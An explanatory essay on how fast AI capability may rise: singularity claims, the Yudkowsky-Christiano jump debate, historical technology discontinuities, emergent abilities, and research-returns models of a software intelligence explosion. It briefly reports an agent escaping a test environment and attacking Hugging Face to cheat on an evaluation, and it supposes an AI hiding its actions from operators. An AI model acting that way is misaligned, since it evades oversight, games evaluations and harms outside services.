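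Altman expects a smooth curve rather than a jump, but he also expects the rise to be fast and predicts that technological progress "will keep accelerating". One reason is that researchers use AI to do AI research faster, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The economic value of AI also pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build more robots. If AI allowed researchers to do a decade's work in a year, the growth rate would rise sharply.

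Altman offers little evidence that the transition will be gentle, except that people quickly got used to chatbots. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replied that a calm start is just "how exponentials work", and that the world becomes strange when somebody builds superintelligence, not when somebody is close to building it. This is a good objection, because steady growth, accelerating growth and a curve heading for a mathematical singularity look much alike in their early years, so the calm of 2025 is consistent with all three. Zvi also complains that Altman passes over the hardest problem, how to make AI reliably do what people want. That matters for how well the transition would go for people, but not for how fast AI's ability would grow.

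In July 2026 Altman went further and said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group answered that the agent was still working on a task people had set, and that OpenAI had been able to shut it down. If the singularity arrives gradually, as Altman believes, almost any new ability can be taken as a sign of it, so his announcement is little evidence of whether progress is speeding up.

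### Why there may be no moment of human-level AI

If AI improves gradually, there might be no recognisable date on which it reaches human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it is superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, so two equally reasonable formulas might give the same AI system very different intelligence scores.

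The table shows an imaginary AI system with three skills. A score of 1 equals the level of the best human expert, and every score doubles each year.

| Skill | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Law | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Management | 1/64 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

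The ordinary average of the three scores reaches 1 after 2.2 years. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, reaches 1 after 3.3 years. If human-level AI must match the experts at everything, it arrives after six years, when the system is already 32 times better than the best programmer. The system never has the same pattern of abilities as a human expert. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop, observed that developers would have to "dumb down" some of today's chatbots' skills to make them match the human pattern.

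Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that if intelligence had a single scale, AI would have to pass the human point on it, just as every climber passes the three-quarter mark on the way to a summit. But they deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit. They also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI works differently from a brain, so they consider AI that beats people at virtually everything much less likely than AI that beats them at some things but not others.

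That prediction is weaker than the rest of their argument. A different design makes different strengths likely, but it doesn't guarantee that humans will stay ahead at any particular task. Manual dexterity, one of their examples of a human strength, isn't usually considered intellectual work. Their criticism doesn't refute the idea of broadly superhuman AI, because that idea requires AI to outperform humans at nearly all tasks, not to reach some overall score. But when such AI would arrive depends on which tasks are counted.

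### The feedback loop in AI research

All the steady routes face the same objection. Broadly superhuman AI would also be better than people at AI research, so AI would be helping to design its successors well before it reached that level. According to this objection, the feedback loop would turn the steady doubling into an explosion before AI surpassed people broadly.

The objection is right that AI's abilities feed back into its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, which speeds up its work, although AI cannot yet develop its own successor without people. But the objection does not show that this feedback will be strong enough to cause an explosion. METR (2026) notes that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any such feedback, while others reserve the term for strong feedback.

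Suppose researchers take a year to double algorithmic efficiency, and each doubling makes AI useful enough to double the speed of research. If the next doubling requires twice as much research, it also takes a year, and growth stays exponential at a constant rate. If it requires three times as much, it takes 18 months, and progress slows down. If it requires only one and a half times as much, it takes nine months, the doubling after that takes less than seven, and growth accelerates. AI contributes equally to research in all three cases. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same three outcomes for a more general model, and they estimate that the feedback loop between AI and research is still too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

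The loop can also be strong for a while and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip, are one example. If a kernel already runs at 50 percent of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. Similarly, if two stages of training each use half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, AI can at most double the efficiency of training overall.

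Steady progress therefore doesn't rule out a feedback loop. AI's growing contribution may be making up for research that is getting harder, or for slower growth in staff and chips. Whether AI passes people at a steady pace depends on whether its contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining research, and on how much of the work must still wait for chips, experiments or people. A loop that eventually accelerates might also begin so slowly that ordinary research takes AI past the best experts first, which is the order of events in Good's and Chalmers's arguments.

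### Faster AI research without broad superiority

AI progress could also accelerate without broadly superhuman AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so a system that was superhuman at making training more efficient could speed up that research just as much even if it were mediocre at running a hospital.

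In an extreme case, algorithmic efficiency might double in 12 months, then in six, then in three, and so on, reaching a mathematical singularity after two years. Suppose that broad capabilities gain 8 percent from the first doubling, 4 percent from the second, 2 percent from the third, and so on, because they increasingly depend on data that better algorithms cannot replace. Broad capabilities would then improve at a nearly constant 8 percent a year while efficiency grew faster and faster. Even infinitely many doublings would raise them by only about 17 percent in total, so a system that began at half the human standard would end at 58 percent of it.

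Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress where answers are easy to check, including algorithm design and much of mathematics and programming. They think a near-term acceleration in these areas is more likely than a broad one. AI might then solve long-standing mathematical problems while progressing slowly in fields where answers are harder to check.

Progress in narrow capabilities could still spread to broad ones. An AI system working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns new skills from very few examples. This would ease the shortage of data that had held back the broad capabilities, which could then begin to accelerate too.

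## Whether ability jumps as it passes human level

A single advance that took AI from well below human level to well above it would preempt any gradual path to superhuman AI. Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that such an advance is likely, first against the economist Robin Hanson and later against Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. They disagree about whether ability will jump, which is different from rising quickly. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that AI's help with its own development doesn't by itself produce a jump. If that help increases gradually, progress speeds up gradually too. A jump would require the ability to self-improve to arrive suddenly.

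### Chimpanzees, uranium and the missing ingredient

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 passage in which he takes this as mild evidence that general intelligence has a critical threshold, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

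In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), a line-by-line reply to an essay by Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that there must be small changes to a brain that improve it in many fields at once, including fields that played no part in its evolution. He reasons that evolution adds only a few genes at a time and selected our ancestors for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, yet the resulting brains could also do nuclear physics.

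*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, notes that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase changed little, but the second led to language, mathematics and spacecraft. If AI followed the same pattern, developers could enlarge their models many times with modest results, then enlarge them once more and get something that transforms the world. However, size may not be the main factor. According to Yudkowsky's outline of his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, better "software" probably accounts for most of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus*, an early relative.

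The nuclear-pile analogy comes from Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. In 1942, physicists under Enrico Fermi stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits each split causes. If k is below 1, a single split leads to 1/(1 − k) splits in total, which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Once k reaches 1, the reaction sustains itself. Fermi calculated that this would happen between layers 56 and 57, so adding one layer much like the others changed how the whole pile behaved.

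The analogy to a nuclear pile shows that gradual inputs can suddenly change how a process grows, but it doesn't support a jump in ability, because a reaction just above the threshold starts small and then grows. The physicists could also see the threshold coming, because the total number of splits rises ever more steeply as k, the average number of new splits each split causes, approaches 1. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting when they would reach such a threshold.

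Yudkowsky also argues that many inventions don't work until somebody finds a missing ingredient. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80 percent slower than their successful aircraft. An earlier system may contain 95 percent of the technology and still have far less than 10 percent of the impact. For example, AlphaGo used mostly familiar methods, yet it broke the trend in computer Go.

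Sometimes AI can have a sudden effect because of a threshold in its surroundings, without a jump in ability. An AI system that could hide 95 percent of its actions from its operators would have reason to behave well, while one that could hide everything might act against them. Alexander gives a simpler example, in which an AI system's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper. When it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Ability grows fast but at the same rate in both years, so it never jumps, even though its effect on the world is sudden.

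### The replies of Hanson and Christiano

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) credits human success to culture. Language let people pass on insights precisely, and free hands and wide travels gave them more uses for what they learned. Culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough of it to accumulate, when the benefits become large. Chimpanzees could not copy enough of it to catch up. On this account, humans came to dominate without a much better brain design. If Hanson is right, AI may not have a similar threshold ahead of it, because developers can train it on existing human culture.

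Hanson also doubts that one powerful insight into thinking remains undiscovered. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements, and that widely useful ideas are rare and need many others to support them. Intelligence covers nearly all mental tasks, so an idea that improved them all at once would be exceptional. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that academic progress is not "lumpy" in any field, judging by how often researchers cite each paper.

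The later history of AI supports Hanson only in part. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his expectation that serious AI projects would import the contents of Cyc, a large database of hand-entered knowledge. Developers instead trained general-purpose networks on raw text. But those networks owe much of their ability to vast amounts of content and computing power, both of which Hanson had stressed.

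Christiano replies to the chimpanzee argument that evolution was not selecting for skill at technology or science. Such skill did little to help chimpanzees survive, so evolution could leave easy improvements unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department, then sees sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight when it finally opens one. But AI companies want their systems to be useful, so they should make any simple change that brings a large gain as soon as they can.

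Christiano also argues that a slightly worse version of a useful system usually comes first, and that the worse version is still very useful. Extremely capable AI would therefore arrive in a world that slightly less capable AI had already transformed. He expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that even this is much faster growth than any mainstream view predicts. According to Alexander, Christiano gives a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

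Yudkowsky accepts that developers aim at general ability more directly than evolution did, but argues that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can produce a very broad gain, and that a different process need not progress more smoothly. He is right that Christiano's reply doesn't establish smooth progress, but it does weaken the chimpanzee example as evidence for a jump. Alexander ended up convinced that the example deserves little weight.

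If Christiano's reasoning is right, the historical record should also show that jumps are rare in the qualities engineers work hardest to improve and more common in those they neglect. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* similarly predicts jumps where few people are working on a problem, as with aircraft in 1903, or where nothing works until every part is in place, as with nuclear weapons. Guns met neither condition, and they improved gradually through many inventions. AI now attracts enormous effort, so a jump would most likely require the second condition.

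### Jumps in past technologies

The research group AI Impacts searched for jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, which is a 95-year discontinuity.

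AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found discontinuities of at least ten years in 20 of them. Many were in patchy data, where a departure from trend may mean little. Only ten events clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead. About a third of the trends contained such a jump, and these jumps accounted for an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress. The group chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the true frequency is probably lower. *A Prior for Technological Discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, lists 12 with big discontinuities and includes a guess that four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

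Several of the ten events happened when something other than the measured quantity crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could not fly far. Aircraft became faster over the next 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the ocean. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record speed roughly quadrupled at once. Aircraft speed itself had not suddenly increased, and someone tracking both speed and range could have predicted the jump in the record.

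Nuclear weapons are closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. In 1945 they became about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The bomb drew on a new source of energy, needed a critical mass of material and followed a huge investment. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

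The pattern of jumps partly fits Christiano's reasoning. Grace found more jumps in secondary features of a product than in measures of how well it does its main job. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Developers treat general ability as the main goal of AI research, so there is reason to expect fewer jumps in it. But product features are easier to measure, so jumps in them are easier to find.

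Jumps often came with a change in the growth rate. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as such a change. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could carry electricity without resistance, or superconduct, had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year. In 1987 it jumped from around 30 to more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, and then rose by nearly six degrees a year. Grace describes this link as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI ability would suggest that faster progress will follow.

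The size of British warships even seemed to be heading for a mathematical singularity, following a curve that would have become infinite in the late 1860s. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It never filled its cargo holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for another forty years.

Neither of the AI trends in the survey contained a ten-year discontinuity. One was the rating of the best chess programs, which rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a rating four years ahead of the trend stands out. The other was image recognition, where the neural network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition and helped start the boom in deep learning. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent of images, while every other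 entry since 2010 had mislabelled at least 25 percent. This put AlexNet only a few years ahead of the trend, which was just two years old.

Ten years is a high threshold in a field that moves this fast. If a quantity doubles every year, a jump equal to ten years of progress multiplies it by 1,024, while a jump equal to three years multiplies it by only eight and would not count. The survey is therefore good evidence that very large jumps are uncommon, but weaker evidence against a jump that would take AI from somewhat below the best experts to somewhat above them.

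### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts also measured how long AI took to go from a human beginner's level to the level of the best humans. If ability usually jumped near human level, these periods would be short.

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best player, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | World champion, 1994 | About 38 |
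| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Above the best player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| *StarCraft*, a strategy video game | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 |
| Labelling ImageNet pictures | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The dates for beginner level are often uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) bases its date partly on a television demonstration, and Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, cautions that beating one strong professional doesn't make a program better than all of them. The figure in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*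 covers only the last part of the range, and even that part took a decade.

Chess has the most useful record, because its ratings continue beyond human level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a rating of about 800 for the first complete program, in 1957, and 2,902 for the program that overtook the best human rating, in 2006. The average gain was about 43 points a year over that period and about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best program had reached 3,558. The early ratings are rough, and computers and people are rated in different pools, but there is no sign that progress jumped or stalled when programs passed the world's best player.

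AI crossed the human performance range fastest in image labelling. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) based its standard for untrained people on five people, and its standard for trained people on one person who had studied many of the categories. A champion with years of practice might have set a much higher standard. Still, the result shows that crossing the human range need not take decades, especially once a new method attracts money and researchers.

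A gradual rise in ability can also look like a jump when AI replaces people all at once. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of self-driving cars, which must be good enough at every part of driving before anyone allows them on the road. By then they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer even though the software had improved steadily for years. But AI Impacts notes that new technology can usually take over a task in stages, so drivers can use the bicycle detector long before they give up the wheel. It adds that although a company can run a new AI system on a vast number of computers at once, total ability rises only slightly if those computers were already running a slightly worse system.

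### Emergent abilities in language models

From 2022, researchers debated whether language models showed jumps in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. In several arithmetic tests, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply in versions above a certain size. Nobody could have predicted this rise by extrapolating from the smaller models.

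Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer, and an answer counts only if every digit is right. If the model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that chance raised to the tenth power.

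| Each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten digits right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 90.4% |

The top row rises fairly steadily, but the bottom row stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the sharp rise became smooth. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

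This finding explains many of the jumps but not all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when measured with smoother scores. All-or-nothing scores can also be the right ones. A calculator that gets nine digits out of ten right is useless to an accountant, so what people can do with it jumps when the last errors disappear, as in Alexander's IQ example.

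### ARC-AGI-3 and mathematics in 2026

The steepest recent rise on a well-known test was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments where the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

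This fast rise is poor evidence of a jump in general ability. The designers of such tests choose problems that current models fail, so scores start near zero and miss any progress models make before they can solve those problems. Two scores eight months apart also can't distinguish one leap from a quick climb over several models. Astra's scores on the two setups differ by almost 30 points, so the software around a model can matter as much as months of work on the model itself. Because people could already solve every environment, even a score of 100 percent shows that AI matched people at these puzzles, not that it surpassed them.

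The rise shows that AI models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. But to show a jump in general ability, scores would have to leap at the same time on many unrelated tests, including some that developers had not been trying to improve. Over the same period, METR's time horizons on mostly software tasks kept doubling every few months, which is very fast but less abrupt.

Mathematics provides stronger evidence of superhuman ability. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

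Other results needed less human help. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. The same month, OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies strict limits on how well efficient algorithms can approximate the best solutions to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. The best specialists had tried and failed to settle these questions, so AI is now superhuman at finding at least some kinds of proof.

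Mathematical ability may have risen steadily even though the results came in a cluster, because a famous problem is also an all-or-nothing test. If AI's ability started at 50 and rose by a steady ten points a year, and twenty famous problems had difficulties between 95 and 100, AI would solve none of them for four and a half years and then all twenty within six months.

The proofs also do not show that AI has passed people in other fields. In mathematics, a computer can check each attempt, so a model can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. This is much harder in fields such as management. Success in mathematics is still better evidence of broad ability than success in chess, because a hard proof requires long chains of reasoning and new ideas. It may also matter more for future AI progress, because researchers use mathematics to develop the algorithms that train AI.

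## When AI that improves AI keeps speeding up

Even without a jump in ability, AI progress could keep speeding up if AI's contribution to research grew faster than the difficulty of further gains. Researchers study this balance with an equation from the economics of innovation.

### The growth equation

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt the speed at which it rises. The standard equation is

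dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p determines how much faster progress becomes as A rises. Doubling A doubles the speed of progress if p is 1, less than doubles it if p is lower, and more than doubles it if p is higher. The table shows A at several times t, assuming k and the starting value of A are both 1.

| Exponent | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 1.5 | t = 1.9 | t = 1.99 |
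|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| p = 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| p = 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 4 | 16 | 400 | 40,000 |

At p = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 0.69 units of time. At p = 0.7, the first three doublings take 0.77, 0.95 and 1.17 units. Here A still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

At p = 1.5, the first three doublings take 0.59, 0.41 and 0.29 units of time, each about 0.71 times as long as the one before. At this ratio, infinitely many doublings take exactly 2 units in total. The solution is A = 4/(2 − t)², which has a mathematical singularity at t = 2.

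In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. Any exponent above 1 therefore produces a singularity in this equation, but the singularity can be far off. At p = 1.1, each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the last and A diverges at t = 10. At p = 1.01, A diverges at t = 100.

### Jones's model of research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research that helps to explain where p comes from:

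dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Jones wrote the equation for a whole economy, where A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time may try the same idea or lose time coordinating, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace of research. If λ is 0.6, the pace rises by about 52 percent.

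The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of A cuts its growth rate by about 29 percent. With a fixed workforce, the equation takes the form dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 − β. Since β is positive, p is below 1 and A's growth rate falls as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues report that p is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which have needed more and more research to keep growing steadily.

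Steady growth requires the workforce to grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. If the workforce and A both grow at constant rates, the growth rate of A divided by that of the workforce equals λ/β. This ratio is r, the returns to research. Economists can therefore estimate r from two historical growth rates without measuring λ and β separately. When r is 2, doubling the cumulative research effort doubles efficiency twice.

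### When AI does the research

Suppose AI takes over all the research. The amount of AI labour is then the available compute multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, or L = CA. If the compute C stays fixed, substituting CA for L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

so p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, while the harder problems that remain divide the growth rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. That is the same as saying that λ/β is greater than 1, so p exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

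| λ | β | r = λ/β | p = 1 + λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.93 |

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. In the last two rows r is 2, yet doubling times shrink much faster when λ is 0.6 than when it is 0.2. The notation is also easy to confuse, because Ord uses r for the exponent p. The third row has an r of 1.1 in Ord's notation and 1.2 in most other work.

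The substitution L = CA treats a gain in efficiency purely as an increase in the number of AI workers, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and not an intelligence explosion. Ord considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But the extra workers might still contribute little if they weren't good enough to begin with. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

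They also warn against applying Jones's equation to very sudden changes. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. It doesn't limit how much research can happen at once, so under the equation a large enough workforce would produce any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

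### Estimates of the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. They argued that this is plausible because r could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does all the research.

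In a follow-up to that work, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) say the best data on r come from computer vision. Epoch AI found that each time the number of computer-vision researchers doubled, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times. But those researchers were also getting more chips every year, and their models differed from the AI systems that would automate research. Davidson and Houlden therefore make five adjustments to the estimate.

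| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Researchers would no longer get more compute for experiments | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer find the easy improvements that open up at each larger scale of hardware | 1.7 |
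| Developers will use up some of the remaining improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final value of r is so close to 1 that small changes in the adjustments matter. The first adjustment multiplies r by 2, which Davidson and Houlden chose as a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 and keeping the other adjustments the same gives a final r of almost exactly 1, at which progress would not accelerate. Their range for r is wide, from 0.4 to 3.6, and implies about a 60 percent chance that r is above 1.

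Ho and Whitfill made separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, using the number of published papers to represent research effort. Their central estimates are all above 1, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty ranges extend below 1.

Counting papers misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, most language models use residual connections, which pass information around layers of a network and owe much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. By their figures, each year spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold, staff grew about 2.3-fold, and training efficiency tripled. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, its approximate share of research spending. These numbers give an r of about 0.96.

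This method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's. Including it would reduce the measured growth in effort and so raise r. The efficiency figure is also an average, so it can't show whether progress sped up when developers began training models to reason step by step.

None of Ho and Whitfill's estimates accounts for the possibility that compute stops growing. If AI labour multiplied while compute stayed fixed, and labour made up only a third of the research input, r would fall by about two-thirds. All their estimates would then be below 1, and progress would stop accelerating.

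Davidson and Houlden's two adjustments for fixed hardware together reduce r by a similar amount, nearly three-fifths. Their estimate is still above 1, mainly because they had first almost tripled r to allow for more capable models and for improvements after training. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much making AI researchers smarter helps research, compared with adding more researchers of the same ability. Ho and Whitfill think the answer could raise or lower r. Smarter researchers might be extremely productive, but intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than training efficiency, so if research has to increase intelligence rather than efficiency, its returns have been lower.

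Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Much of the measured gain in efficiency may also come from a few changes that help more at larger training scales. If so, some of past researchers' apparent success came from growing hardware, and AI systems doing research with a fixed stock of chips could not expect the same returns.

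### How far a software-only explosion might go

Davidson and Houlden used their estimate of r to simulate AI progress after full automation. In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's computing power then stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice.

They had to estimate how much faster software progress would become at the moment of automation, and chose a range from 2 to 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8. Part of the evidence was a survey of only five AI researchers, whose guesses about the effect on AI progress as a whole ranged from twofold to twentyfold.

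Davidson and Houlden also needed to estimate how far software can improve before it reaches a practical limit. They start from a rough calculation that training the first fully automated system would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a person's lifetime of learning. Software could also become more efficient than human learning, since people live for a limited time and spend much of it on things unrelated to their work. Their estimate, which they acknowledge involves a good deal of guesswork, puts the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above that system, equal to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit, so every explosion eventually ends.

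They found about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress, at the recent rate, would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that ten years would. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into four months were about 40 and 10 percent. They describe this as an intermediate view between expecting no explosion and expecting AI to go from human level to superintelligence within days.

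The main forecast, three years of AI progress in one year, could come true through a single lasting speed-up, without self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. A constant eightfold speed-up would deliver eight years of software progress in a year.

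Fitting ten years of progress into one would require software to improve at an average of 20 times its recent pace. An eightfold initial speed-up can't deliver that unless progress then accelerates a great deal. At the median settings it doesn't, and most of the gain comes from the initial speed-up. Those settings give a p of only 1.05, so each doubling at first takes about 97 percent as long as the one before, and r falls below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit.

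The simulation may overstate even that, because weaker AI systems would have made some of the easy improvements before full automation. Davidson and Houlden tested a version with gradual automation and reached broadly the same conclusion. They have little confidence in the exact numbers.

In this scenario, AI starts by matching human experts in AI research and within a year or so becomes far better than human experts in many other fields. That would be a sharp transition in the sense of a fast rise, but it assumes that AI masters all of AI research first. The simulation shows only what would follow from full automation, and people still do much of the research today.

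### Whether today's loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues derived a test that doesn't require full automation. It multiplies three quantities:

1. The returns to research, r.
2. The proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
3. The number of points AI gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.72 (the mathematical constant e).

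Together these cover one trip around the loop, from better algorithms to more capable AI, to more effective research, and back to better algorithms. If their product is above 1, AI progress keeps accelerating even if staff and compute stay constant. If it is below 1, progress slows unless people add more.

Algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the supply of chips have each roughly tripled every year, so the returns to research are about 1. For the third quantity, Cunningham and colleagues use 6.5 points, equivalent to 4.5 points per doubling. They take this from the effect of extra training compute and assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The remaining quantity must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

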